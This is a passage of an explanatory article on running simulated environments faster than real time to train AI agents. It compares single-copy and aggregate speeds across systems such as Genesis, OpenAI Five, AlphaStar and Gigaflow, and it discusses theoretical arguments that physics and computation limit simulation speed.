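# Time-accelerated simulation for training and studying AI agents, and the limits on its speed

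## What accelerated simulation is and how its speed is measured

Accelerated simulation means running an AI agent in a simulated environment, such as a video game, a kitchen with a robot in it, or the space around a docking port, so that the agent gathers experience faster than it could in the real world. Researchers train agents this way because learning by trial and error takes an enormous number of trials. They also use simulation to study finished agents. *The role of simulation in scalable robotics*, from the robotics company Genesis AI, reports that evaluations of the company's models became about a hundred times faster over a year once they ran in simulation.

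The extra speed can come from two places. A single simulated world may run faster than real time, or a computer may run thousands of worlds in parallel, each perhaps no faster than real time. Published figures usually combine the two, but finding out whether simulation has a speed limit requires measuring them separately.

### The agent, the environment and the learning loop

Gymnasium's *Basic Usage*, the introductory page of a widely used software library, opens with the standard beginner's exercise, in which a program must keep a pole hinged to a cart upright by pushing the cart left or right along a track. The program is the agent, and the cart, pole, track and their physics are the environment. At each step, the agent receives an observation of four numbers (the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle and how fast that angle is changing) and picks one of the two pushes. The environment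 then returns a new observation and a reward, which in this exercise is one point per step. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy, usually a neural network.

An episode runs from one reset of the environment to the next. In Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, an episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, the cart reaches the edge of the track, or 500 steps have passed. A rollout is one recorded run of a policy in an environment, and it may cover a whole episode or part of one.

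An untrained policy pushes more or less at random, and the pole soon falls. Reinforcement learning improves the policy by alternating between two phases. *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Bharthulwar, Tao and Su, 2025) describes the form common in robotics. In the collecting phase, N copies of the environment each run the current policy for K steps, producing a batch of N × K recorded steps. In the updating phase, the algorithm estimates whether each action led to more reward than the policy usually gets from that situation, and adjusts the network to make the better actions more likely. Then the new policy collects the next batch. The goal is to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step, γ is a number below 1 that makes early rewards count for more, and the sum runs over the horizon,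 the number of steps over which actions and their results count.

The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), keeps each update small. It compares the probability that the new policy gives an action with the probability under the old one, and stops rewarding further change once that ratio moves too far from 1 (Mayor, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*). Small updates mean many rounds, and every round needs fresh experience. During a round, all the copies follow the same fixed policy, so if one copy falls, the others can't act on what was learned from it until the next round.

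### Simulated time and wall-clock time

Each step of cart-pole covers 0.02 seconds of simulated time, according to a reimplementation on docs.rs that copies Gymnasium's constants, so an episode that reaches the 500-step limit covers ten seconds. Simulated time is separate from wall-clock time, which is the time that passes for the people running the simulation. Software can run the two at the same rate or at different rates. In NVIDIA's robot simulator Isaac Sim, according to a reply in the forum thread *How faster does Isaac Sim can run than real time?*, the interactive application keeps pace with real time where possible, while a standalone script computes its steps as fast as the machine allows. In many training set-ups, the simulation also pauses until the agent supplies its next action, such as a push on the cart. This arrangement is called lockstep, and it means a slow agent loses no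 simulated time while it computes, though its developers still have to wait.

The speed of one copy of an environment follows from two numbers:

single-copy speed = time step ÷ computing time per step

If a step covers 0.02 seconds of simulated time and takes 0.002 seconds to compute, that copy of the simulation runs at ten times real time. A simulation of a fairly detailed humanoid robot runs at about that speed on a workstation. In *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a set of household tasks for a simulated Unitree G1, one copy runs at 360 to 550 control steps a second, each covering 0.02 seconds, or 7 to 11 times real time. Rendering the views from the robot's three cameras, at only 84 by 84 pixels each, reduces that to 4 to 6 times.

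Each control step in *BiGym 2.0* contains 20 physics steps of one millisecond, because the physics must be computed at shorter intervals than the robot's decisions. Someone could therefore report the same run as 7,200 to 11,000 steps per second by counting physics steps. A figure in steps per second means little without the kind of step and the amount of simulated time it covers.

### Adding up the copies

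Most of the dramatic figures come from graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out the same calculation on thousands of sets of numbers at once. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUSimBench*, a comparison of seven simulators that run on such chips, measure throughput like this:

throughput = (number of copies × steps per copy) ÷ elapsed wall-clock time

Multiplying the throughput by the time step gives the aggregate speed, which is the sum of the single-copy speeds. Dividing this by the number of copies gives the average speed per copy.

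Their highest throughput for a robot arm came from Genesis, an open-source physics simulator. On one consumer GPU, with no images to render, Genesis ran 2¹⁷ (131,072) copies of an arm making random movements and computed 11.124 million steps a second across all of them. The time step was 0.01 seconds. So:

11,124,000 × 0.01 = 111,240 simulated seconds per wall-clock second, in aggregate

111,240 ÷ 131,072 ≈ 0.85 simulated seconds per wall-clock second, per copy

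At about 111,000 times real time, an hour of computing yields more than twelve years of arm movement, added up across all the copies. Each arm moves a little slower than a real one would, so each copy simulates only about 51 minutes in that hour. The speed figure that accompanied the launch of Genesis, which the news site The Decoder reported as 43 million frames a second, or 430,000 times faster than real time, is also a total across copies. Nobody can work out how fast any one world ran from that figure without knowing the number of copies.

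A single arm can exceed 0.85, because the copies share the chip and each can run faster when there are fewer of them. *SmallSatSim* (2026), a toolkit for spacecraft robots, measures this trade-off between the number of copies and the speed of each for a simple free-floating craft on one data-centre GPU.

| Copies | Speed of each copy (× real time) | Aggregate speed (× real time) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 225 | 225 |
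| 128 | 185 | 23,635 |
| 1,024 | 161 | 164,992 |
| 4,096 | 134 | 547,112 |

Going from one copy to 4,096 slows each copy by about 40% but multiplies the total speed by roughly 2,400, because simulating one small spacecraft leaves most of the chip idle. Simulations that need more computation per copy fill the chip with fewer copies. In *CRESSim-Neo* (2026), a simulator for surgical robotics, cart-pole reaches 2.03 million steps a second with 8,192 copies on one GPU, whereas a task of pushing a soft body stops getting faster at around 512 copies and reaches only 8,860 steps a second.

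Hardware and software that suit many copies of a simulation can be a poor choice for one. *BiGym 2.0* uses the physics simulator MuJoCo, which comes in several versions. MuJoCo's documentation distinguishes throughput, the total number of steps per unit of time, from latency, the time that one step takes. The original version is designed for low latency, and a GPU version, MuJoCo Warp, is designed for high throughput. According to the documentation, a single scene can run ten times slower on another GPU version, MJX, than on the original version with an ordinary processor.

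Measured speed also depends on what the elapsed time includes. Zhang and colleagues timed only the physics. The throughput formula in *Isaac Lab* (2025), which describes NVIDIA's framework for robot learning, divides the number of steps by simulation time plus learning time, so it gives a lower figure for the same simulator. In *FlashNav* (2026), a system for training robots to navigate, training ran at 72.3% of the simulator's stand-alone throughput with 64 copies and 31.4% with 1,024.

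### Many short runs and one long one

At an aggregate speed of 111,000 times real time, parallel copies of a simulation together produce about twelve years of experience in an hour. For some purposes, this may be as useful as twelve years of practice in a single copy. Mayor and colleagues trained PPO on ten Atari games with the amount of data fixed, once with 8 copies that ran 128 steps between updates and once with 128 copies that ran 8. The second arrangement scored higher. Successive moments of one game resemble each other, while separate copies reach different parts of it, so the batch covers more situations. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) found something similar for tasks with safety constraints. At equal batch size, extra copies earned more reward than longer rollouts in most cases, and took less wall-clock time. Longer rollouts record more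 of what an action led to, so the algorithm relies less on its own predictions of the future, but the resulting estimates are noisier.

The substitution gets harder when consequences take a long time to arrive. Suppose an episode lasts 500 steps, each rollout lasts 10, and all the copies start together. The first batch then contains only steps 1 to 10, the second only steps 11 to 20, and so on for 50 updates until all the copies reset. Bharthulwar and colleagues found that this hurts learning, probably because the network forgets the early part of the task while it trains on the later parts. They instead started the copies at staggered points in the episode, so that every batch mixed early and late steps. On simulated robot tasks, this led to faster learning and better final performance. But their program has to play the first 300 steps to start a copy at step 300, so staggering doesn't shorten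 the sequence.

In *BiGym 2.0*, an attempt at block stacking may last 8,750 control steps, or 175 simulated seconds. At 7 to 11 times real time, a full attempt takes a tolerable 16 to 25 seconds on the wall clock. Running a thousand more copies would add a thousand more attempts without shortening any of them. If a task's outcome appeared only after a simulated year, a simulation running at the Genesis arms' speed of 0.85 times real time would take about 14 months to produce its first result, and all 131,072 copies would finish at the same time.

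Whether this is a serious handicap depends on what agents will have to learn. In a passage quoted in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton expect future agents to "inhabit streams of experience, rather than short snippets of interaction". Parallel copies of such an agent could pool what they learn, but each would still have to go through its first month before its second, unless it could start from a suitable saved state.

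### Two meanings of "a lower bound"

The user who started the Isaac Sim thread wondered whether the time for rendering and physics "has a lower bound". For simulation speed, the phrase can refer to two different questions.

The minimum wall-clock time a computer needs to compute one simulated second limits how fast a single copy of a simulation can run. Running more copies does not raise this limit. The limit depends on the simulated world and how much of its detail the simulator has to track.

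The phrase can also mean the lowest speed at which a simulation is still worth running, which depends on its purpose. A person who steers a simulated robot by hand needs the simulation to keep up with real time. Training mostly needs a large amount of experience. According to Stanford's *Simulating Virtual Worlds to Train Agents* (2023), a course lecture, even the simple task of navigating to a given point took billions of steps of experience before learned policies beat traditional methods. If each step covered a tenth of a second, a billion steps would take more than three years in one copy of the simulation running at real time, which is too slow for nearly any project. A thousand such copies would need a little over a day. The Genesis arms each run slower than real time, so they are very well suited to training short movements but impractical for a task that lasts a year, because a single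 attempt would take more than a year.

Researchers disagree about how much either bound matters. Enthusiasts for parallel hardware hold that running more copies on more chips can multiply simulated experience almost freely. Theorists argue that physics and the mathematics of computation limit how fast any machine can work out what a world does next, however good the program. Others argue that the main limit is the time needed for real experiments and measurements, which cannot be hurried and which determine how far a simulator can be trusted. Developers of learned simulators, which are neural networks that predict what an environment will do next, expect to skip much of the slow calculation.

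## The view that simulated experience can be multiplied almost freely

People who hold this view think they can get more experience by buying more computing power. If a task needs a thousand times more practice, they run a thousand times as many copies of the simulated world, and training takes about as long as before. In *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks*, Joshi, Xu and colleagues (2025) advise robotics researchers to care more about wall-clock time than about the number of steps a method needs, because more GPUs can easily supply more steps. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) similarly argues that recordings of human driving are costly to expand, whereas the range of situations a simulation covers grows directly with the computing used.

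The best argument for the view is that, in about ten years, the simulated experience used to train a leading agent grew from weeks of Atari play to thousands of years of driving, while the hardware shrank from a data centre to a single machine.

### Computing less at each step

The simplest way to speed up a simulated world is to leave things out of the calculation, usually starting with the images. A game or robot simulator tracks positions, speeds and other quantities and draws images from them for people to look at, but an agent can read those quantities directly. In *stable-envs-v1*, a library of simulated environments, 256 copies of a simple block-pushing task run 1.7 times faster when the program draws no frames (BuGhanem, Capuano and colleagues, 2026).

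The saving from not drawing frames is much larger for a modern video game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, an agent for a game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. Drawing every frame would have multiplied the project's computing many times over, so the agent received about 16,000 numbers at each step, covering roughly what a human player could find out by clicking around the map.

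A second way to reduce computation is to choose actions less often. Neighbouring frames of a game differ very little, so an agent loses little by deciding only on some of them. DeepMind's 2013 Atari agent repeated each action for four frames in most games. Running the game took far less computation than running the neural network, so the agent could play nearly four times as many games in the same time. OpenAI Five also acted on every fourth frame. Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second, so a typical 45-minute match needed about 20,000 decisions instead of 81,000. Fewer decisions also make learning easier, because fewer steps separate an action from its result.

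These savings speed up training only to the extent that the simulator was slowing it down. BuGhanem and colleagues sped up frame rendering by up to 24 times, but when they used their library to train a neural network that learns from images, training ran at most 1.33 times as fast. On the block-pushing task, it went from 4.58 to 6.09 updates a second, and it reached only 6.77 when the frames were already in the GPU's memory. The rest of the time went to the network's own calculations, which a faster simulator can't shorten.

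### Thousands of games on processor clusters

Much larger gains came from running many copies of the simulation. DeepMind's 2015 Atari agent trained on about 38 days of play for each game. To gather more, developers spread copies over the cores of a computer's main processor (CPU), as libraries such as EnvPool do, and then over many computers.

OpenAI Five took this approach further than anyone had before. It learned by self-play, with the policy playing against its latest version in 80% of matches and against older versions in the rest. Berner and colleagues describe a system in which CPUs ran the game, a pool of GPUs ran the policy on batches of about 60 observations and sent back the actions, and up to 1,536 other GPUs computed the learning updates. The game machines sent in their data about once a minute, so learning never had to wait for a match to end.

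Each match ran at about half real time, so a 45-minute match took an hour and a half. At that speed the machines could run slightly more than twice as many matches at once, so the total amount of play increased.

OpenAI reports a total of about 45,000 years of play over ten months. Training took up 180 days of that period, an average of 250 years of play a day, or an aggregate speed of about 91,000 times real time. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) reports that a smaller version from June 2018 already played 180 years a day, on 128,000 CPU cores and 256 GPUs. Berner and colleagues estimate that the final agent's learning took 770 petaflop/s-days of computing, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of work at 10¹⁵ operations a second.

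In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. OpenAI then opened it to the public for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. That percentage somewhat overstates its strength, since the human side abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, but only 29 of 3,193 teams beat it. The agent played a reduced version of Dota 2, with 17 of the 117 heroes, and followed hand-written rules for some choices, such as which items to buy.

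AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, needed less practice because it began by imitating human players. It then improved in a league where many versions of the agent played one another, including some trained to find a particular rival's weaknesses. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that each agent experienced up to 200 years of play in 14 days on 16 of Google's TPU chips, an aggregate speed of about 5,200 times real time for a single agent. Vinyals, one of the developers, said in an online question session that 200 years was the maximum for any agent in the league and amounted to about 10 million games.

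AlphaStar beat the professional player Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 in December 2018. It read the state of all visible units directly from the game, whereas a human has to move a camera to see them. MaNa later won an exhibition match against a prototype that did have to move the camera and had trained for only seven days. A later version reached Grandmaster level and ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. The Register (2019) noted that the agent coped badly with tactics it had not met before. It also calculated that the agent's training, on 384 TPUs for 44 days, would have cost an outside customer about $3.2 million, so more simulated experience could be bought, but it was expensive.

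OpenAI used the same training system for a robot. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained a policy called Dactyl to turn a block to a required orientation in the fingers of a human-like hand. 384 machines, each with 16 CPU cores, together produced about two years of simulated experience per hour, which is roughly 17,500 times real time, or a little under three times real time per core. Learning ran on a single machine with eight GPUs.

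Dactyl also avoided rendering images while training its policy, using a method that others later copied. The policy learned from the positions of the fingertips and the block. After training it, the team ran it in simulation, collected a million situations, rendered images of them, and trained a separate network to work out the block's position from three camera views. Two GPUs were enough for the rendering.

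### Keeping the whole loop on one chip

Much of a cluster's work is moving data. Joshi and colleagues explain that in the older arrangement, the CPU computes the physics, observations and rewards, while the GPU runs and trains the neural network. At every step, observations must be copied to the GPU and actions back to the CPU. These transfers are slow compared with the calculations on either chip. A GPU simulator also runs the physics on the GPU, so all the data needed for training stays in the GPU's memory.

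According to *Isaac Lab*, NVIDIA's Isaac Gym, released in 2021, was the first system to train robots on complex tasks entirely on one GPU. The physics engine makes thousands of copies of a scene and stores the robots' positions and velocities in large arrays, with a row for each copy. The policy network reads these arrays and writes its actions to another array, which the engine reads to compute the next step. The learning algorithm uses the same memory to update the network. Training times for complex tasks fell from days to hours. For policies that learn many tasks at once, Joshi and colleagues describe a drop from days or weeks on thousands of CPU cores to hours on one GPU.

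Isaac Lab, which succeeded Isaac Gym, adds realistic camera images, cloth, soft objects and more accurate motor models, and it can run across several GPUs. A program can read and control a robot's motion on the GPU, but it must still go through the CPU to change the robot's mass or the friction of the floor.

Other developers reached the same arrangement in different ways. JAX is a Google library that takes a calculation written for one case and compiles it to run on a GPU for thousands of cases at once. Brax uses JAX to simulate jointed bodies, mostly for walking robots, and Waymax uses it to simulate traffic based on Waymo's recordings of real roads. Madrona borrows its design from video games. It stores each kind of information, such as position or speed, together for every object in every world, so the GPU can update thousands of separate worlds in one pass. The driving simulator GPUDrive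 runs on Madrona.

*SceneFactory* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows what takes up the time in a simulation. It presents a driving simulator, built on Isaac Lab, whose cars have suspension, spinning wheels and tyres that grip the road. The paper compares this simulator with an older one of the same kind that used the same physics engine and the same GPU. Both simulated 64 worlds with 16 cars in each.

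| Part of one step | Older program (ms) | SceneFactory (ms) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 2,934 | 53.8 | 55× |
| Building observations | 1,772 | 23.3 | 76× |
| Rewards and end-of-episode checks | 629 | 29.9 | 21× |
| Applying actions | 299 | 24.9 | 12× |
| Resets and overhead | 49 | 32.4 | 1.5× |
| Whole step | 5,683 | 135 | 42× |

(SceneFactory's parts add up to more than 135 ms because some of them run at the same time.)

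Physics took only about half of the older program's time. If Zhu and colleagues had sped up only the physics, by a factor of 55, a step would still have taken about 2,800 ms, and the whole program would have run only twice as fast. Most of the remaining time went on a Python loop that handled 1,024 cars one after another, looking up each car's position, working out what was visible from it, and checking whether it was about to hit something. SceneFactory does each of these jobs for all the cars in one operation.

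The other two changes concern the physics engine and the training program. The older program put all 64 worlds into one large physics scene, whereas SceneFactory gives the engine separate scenes that it can solve in parallel. SceneFactory also leaves the results on the GPU for the learning algorithm, while the older program copied them to the CPU at every step. Some of the gain in physics speed may come from SceneFactory's simpler car model, which Zhu and colleagues tuned to imitate the older program's more detailed one.

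Each SceneFactory world runs at about a quarter of real time, because a step covers a thirtieth of a second and takes 135 ms to compute. The same run comes to 16 times real time if simulated time is added up across its 64 worlds, or about 250 times if it is added up across its 1,024 cars. The speeds advertised for driving simulators are usually totals across cars.

Dropping the detailed physics makes simulation faster again. SceneFactory's best result with 16 cars per world is 19,250 car-steps a second. GPUDrive, which moves each car by a simple geometric formula, reaches 200,000 to 500,000 during training, counting only the cars that the policy controls. Zhu and colleagues also measured Waymax at 64 million, but a script drove the cars at constant speed, so no policy had to run.

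### Gigaflow: 1.6 billion kilometres in ten days

Gigaflow, a simulator built at Apple, is the most impressive case for the view so far. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving policy trained in it without any human driving data. Each simulated world is a town map with 1 to 150 road users. The program makes 128 map variants by stretching, shearing and flipping eight synthetic towns, which have 136 km of road in all. Every road user starts in a random place and has to reach a random goal. A single small network controls all of them, from pedestrians to lorries.

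If every driver behaved the same way, the policy would learn to deal only with copies of itself. The program therefore randomly varies each road user's size, how sharply it responds to the controls, and how heavily it is penalized for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights or an uncomfortable ride. Some drivers are cautious, and a few will drive against the traffic. The program also makes up to 5% of drivers occasionally blind to other vehicles, and makes up to 10% brake hard for no reason.

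Simulating the world takes very little computation. Each car is a rectangle, and a few lines of trigonometry move it as if it had one front wheel and one back wheel. The simulator detects collisions but does not work out what they do to the cars. It calculates in advance what the road looks like from each metre of lane and looks this up during training. Each step covers 0.3 seconds, in which a car at city speed travels several metres.

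Simulation produced experience so quickly that learning became the slow part of training, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues sped it up by discarding most of that experience. Most driving is uneventful, and the network soon predicts correctly how uneventful moments will turn out, so it has little left to learn from them. Dropping them removed about 80% of the data before each update. Training speed rose from 0.53 million to 1.2 million steps a second, and in tests on a smaller budget the resulting policies also drove better.

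The headline speed follows from these figures:

1,200,000 steps a second × 0.3 seconds = 360,000 simulated seconds per wall-clock second

On one machine with eight GPUs, that comes to 42 years of driving per hour. The sum runs over road users as well as worlds. There were 38,400 worlds with about 75 road users each on average, so:

360,000 ÷ (38,400 × 75) ≈ 0.125 simulated seconds per wall-clock second, per world

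Each town therefore ran at about an eighth of real time. The full training run covered a trillion steps, 9,500 years and 1.6 billion km, and finished in under ten days. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues put the cost at under $5 per million km, so the whole run cost less than $8,000. AlphaStar cost about 400 times as much, though for a very different task.

The cars kept improving throughout training. In one test, an obstruction forces several lanes of a motorway to merge into one. After 100 million steps of training, the cars leave their lanes and crash. After a billion, they drive forward without hitting each other, but only those already near the open lane get through. After 100 billion, they all get through. The cars needed the full trillion steps for a harder test, in which three streams of traffic have to merge without lights. Joshi and colleagues point out that PPO, the algorithm used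 here, stops benefiting from extra copies beyond a certain number. Gigaflow's results concern the total amount of practice, and they show no such limit on the hardest manoeuvres, at least up to a trillion steps.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the finished policy on three outside benchmarks without further training. They compared it with systems that other researchers had trained or designed specifically for each benchmark.

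| Benchmark | Situations | Best rival | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan (Val14) | 1,118 scenarios based on recorded city driving | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| CARLA (Longest6) | Long routes with staged hazards | 83 | 92 |
| Waymax | 44,097 eight-second scenes from recorded driving | 94.3 at most | 99.2 |

All scores are out of 100. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues devised the Waymax score themselves, combining progress and safety, but Gigaflow also did better on collision rate alone, with 0.43% against 4.59% for the best rival, which learned by imitating human drivers. The researchers examined all 187 of the policy's collisions in Waymax and judged that it could have avoided only five. In most of the others, a car controlled by the benchmark swerved into the policy's car, or the scene began with a collision already under way.

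The policy drives well, but not quite like a person. It scored 0.62 on a Waymo test of how closely simulated traffic resembles real traffic, higher than several systems trained on human data but lower than the best system, which scored 0.66.

In another much-quoted result, the policy drove an average of 3 million km between incidents, or 17.5 years of continuous driving. American drivers average about 829,000 km per crash reported to the police. The two numbers don't measure the same thing, because in the Gigaflow test all the other cars followed the same policy on its most careful setting, and every car had the exact positions of its neighbours. The test does show that the simulator can produce long stretches of orderly traffic, which is useful for testing other systems.

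Later work on driving simulators has found weaknesses in Gigaflow. *TerraZero* (2026) objects that it uses only synthetic maps and gives all its agents the same dynamics. The second objection is only partly fair, since Gigaflow varies each vehicle's size and responsiveness, though always within one simple formula. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) tried to reproduce the results with PufferDrive, an open-source simulator, as a step towards driving in the Estonian city of Tartu, but the resulting policies did not match Gigaflow's performance. Using the same amount of computing may not be enough to get the same result, because Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also spent a great deal of effort watching videos of crashes and removing rare bugs, some of them caused by gaps in the road less than a millimetre wide.

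The most serious objection concerns the policy's input. *Pictura* (2026) points out that simulators of this kind give the agent exact positions and speeds, which hardly any sensor on a car could supply. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues accept this. Their answer, which is central to this view, is that realistic camera images would require much more computation per step, but training would take no longer if the developer added enough machines. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* gives an idea of how much images slow a simulator. Its simulator, Gigapixel, renders a simple image for each driver and runs 50,000 steps a second on one GPU, while simulators without images run hundreds of thousands. Gigapixel's speed grows almost in proportion to the number of GPUs.

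### Boxworld: the same approach at a carmaker

Snyder (2026) describes how General Motors uses the method in *Training driving AI at 50,000× real time*. GM's simulator has two modes. One produces detailed sensor data like that from a car's cameras and other instruments. The other, called Boxworld, keeps the position and speed of each vehicle and the rules of the road, but leaves out details such as puddles and potholes. Boxworld runs at 50,000 times real time and covers 1,000 km of driving per second of GPU time.

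Snyder does not say whether the 50,000 counts worlds or vehicles. It is probably a sum over all the vehicles on one GPU, because a thousand kilometres in 50,000 seconds is 20 metres a second, or 72 km/h, a sensible speed for a single car. Gigaflow's 360,000, shared among eight GPUs, comes to 45,000 per GPU. The two separately built simulators are about equally fast by this measure, but Boxworld's cars drive faster.

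GM transfers a driving policy from simulated rectangles to real roads in a way that resembles Dactyl's use of a separate vision network. The policy first trains in Boxworld. GM then runs both modes of the simulator together, representing each situation as both boxes and sensor data. The trained policy receives the boxes and acts as a teacher, while a second network, intended for the car, receives the sensor data and learns to choose the same actions. According to Snyder, 30 minutes of this teaching can pass on the equivalent of 12 hours of reinforcement learning. The computationally demanding sensor data is therefore needed only for the short second stage.

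### Which results reached the real world, and what the tasks share

The game-playing agents trained in the same game they would later play, so there was no gap between the simulation and the real task. But the game's publisher released new versions during training, and OpenAI switched to one of them eight days before the match against the world champions. Berner and colleagues developed methods for transferring the trained network to the altered game, and used them more than twenty times in ten months. Even though the agents could play 250 years of the game a day, starting again after each change would have cost too much.

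Dactyl's policy transferred from simulation to a real robot hand, where it turned a block and an eight-sided prism, even though the crude simulator ignored the hand's tendons and treated its soft fingertips as rigid. Andrychowicz and colleagues credit the success partly to training across many randomly altered versions of the simulated hand. Researchers have used Isaac Gym for more tasks, including walking, grasping and industrial assembly. In one well-known project from 2021, a four-legged robot learned to walk in minutes of simulation and then walked in reality.

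There is less real-world evidence for driving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues worked only in simulation, and say that claims about real roads will require further methods. Snyder presents the network trained with Boxworld's help as the one that will eventually go into a car, but gives no results from the road. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* reports that its policies can drive from real-world observations after a light adjustment of their vision, which partly closes the gap between simulation and reality.

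SceneFactory shows that a policy trained on simpler physics, which takes less compute, can fail when the physics is more detailed. Zhu and colleagues trained one policy with the simple geometric car and another with the detailed one, then tested each with the other car. The policy trained with the simple car always reached its goal with that car, but only 47.3% of the time with the detailed car, which can slide and lean. The policy trained with the detailed car reached its goal 99.5% of the time with the simple one, though it collided far more often than it did with the detailed car.

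The successes simulate worlds whose rules take little computation, either because people invented the rules, as in a video game, or because a rough version of the physics is good enough. Even Dota 2, with hundreds of thousands of lines of game logic, runs on ordinary processors. The soft-body task in *CRESSim-Neo* needed too much computation for its simulated experience to be multiplied nearly as far.

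In each case, too, the developers could write down what counts as success. Dactyl earned a reward at every step for bringing the block closer to its target, with 5 points for reaching it and a penalty of 20 for dropping it. OpenAI Five's goal was to win, but Berner and colleagues found it important to also reward useful intermediate steps such as gathering resources, which they could do because people on the team knew the game well. This is already harder for driving. Snyder lists as an open question how closely a policy trained only on a hand-written reward function can match human driving.

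Feedback also arrives quickly in all these tasks. Dactyl incurs a penalty as soon as it drops a block, and a Gigaflow episode lasts at most six simulated minutes. At an eighth of real-time speed, the longest episode would take about 48 minutes, a small part of a ten-day run.

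## The view that physics and computation set a limit on speed

Gigaflow was fast because it ran many simulated towns at once, though each ran slower than real time. Some theorists argue that a single simulation could never run faster than the world it imitates, even with the best possible machine and program. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) makes the broadest claim, that an exact simulation of the universe, run on a computer inside it, can't go faster than the universe itself. McClean, Rubin and colleagues (2021), in *What the foundations of quantum computer science teach us about chemistry*, argue that a simulation that keeps every quantum detail of a molecule can't run faster than nature.

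The theorems behind these claims are correct, but they apply to simulations that keep full detail or to the hardest systems in some class. They therefore constrain the simulators used for training much less than they seem to.

### A machine that predicts itself

No computer can work out the future of every physical system before it happens. If one could, it could also work out its own future, because it is a physical system too. Suppose its owner connects it to a lamp and instructs it to compute at noon whether the lamp will be on at one o'clock, then do the opposite. If it predicts that the lamp will be on, it switches the lamp off, and if it predicts that the lamp will be off, it switches the lamp on, so either prediction turns out wrong.

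The contradiction arises only if the computer finishes its prediction before the event it predicts. A computer that finishes at two o'clock can't change what the lamp did at one, so the argument looks like it sets a speed limit.

The argument also requires the computer to hold a complete description of itself. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* treats this as a separate obstacle, because the simulated universe would contain the simulating computer, which would contain another simulated universe, and so on without end. *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert, 2024) shows that this nesting is possible, which leaves timing as the only obstacle. The proof uses Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result in logic that lets a program work with its own complete text.

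Wolpert's earlier paper *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems Part I* proves a version in which no computer has to predict itself. It concerns two computers in one universe, A and B, each supposed to answer any question about the future reliably and ahead of time. A is asked whether B will answer yes, and B is asked whether A will answer no. If both are right and A answers yes, then B answers yes, which means that A answers no. If both are right and A answers no, then B answers no, which means that A does not answer no. Both cases are contradictory, so at least one of the computers must be wrong.

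Wolpert's theorem implies that any computer will get some question wrong, even if it is infinitely fast or its input already contains the right answer. The theorem therefore limits reliability rather than speed. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) extends the result to devices that observe, remember or control, and traces all these limits to the device being part of the universe it describes.

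A training simulator is different because the simulated kitchen does not contain the computer that simulates it, and nothing in a real kitchen responds to the simulator's output by doing the opposite.

### Computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram, the founder of the software company Wolfram Research, claims that many systems, even ones that involve no self-prediction, have no formula that gives their future state directly. A planet on a circular orbit does have such a formula, so calculating its position a thousand years ahead takes no more work than calculating it a day ahead. For systems without one, Wolfram says in *Computation All the Way Down*, even someone who knows all the rules may have no better way to find out what the system will do than to run it. Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility.

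The standard examples are cellular automata. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row holds a 0 or a 1, and a fixed rule sets its next value from the current values of the cell and its two neighbours. Some of the 256 possible rules soon settle into a steady pattern, while others, such as rule 30, produce patterns that look random. Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can.

Gorard turned Wolfram's conjecture into a theorem in *The Slowdown Theorem*. Gorard calls an n-step computation reducible if another machine of the same type can reach the same result in fewer than n steps. The machines must be of the same type because a computer with a single memory tape may need about n² steps to do what a computer with several tapes does in n.

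The proof again uses a machine that does the opposite of what is predicted. Gorard considers a computer that aims a cannon, which fires a particle at a wedge so that it bounces up or down depending on the aim. Suppose every system of this kind had a shortcut, a program that found the result in fewer steps than the system takes. The computer could then run the shortcut on its own experiment and, if the answer was "up", aim the cannon so that the particle went down. The shortcut's answer would then be wrong, so at least one such system has no shortcut.

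That conclusion is modest, because the proof assumes a closed, deterministic system that moves in discrete steps and doesn't show how to tell whether a particular system, such as the air around a wing, is irreducible. Gorard also concludes that such an experiment can have an undecidable outcome, meaning one that no program could work out in general. The proof doesn't support this, because computations can be arbitrarily long and still always finish.

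The number of steps also depends on how much a machine does in each one. Israeli and Goldenfeld's *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* groups the cells of a cellular automaton into blocks of N and computes in advance what every combination of three neighbouring blocks leads to after N steps. A program with that table can advance the automaton N steps with one lookup per block, without losing information. The table has 2¹⁵ = 32,768 entries for blocks of five cells and about a billion for blocks of ten, so memory soon limits this method.

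### The no-fast-forwarding theorem

A more precise result from quantum computing sets a minimum amount of work for each unit of simulated time. McClean and colleagues give a quick reason to expect such a minimum. If a computer could simulate every system in half the time the system takes, it could simulate a copy of itself in half the time. The simulated copy could simulate another, and so on, until any calculation took almost no time. This reasoning assumes the extra layers need no extra memory.

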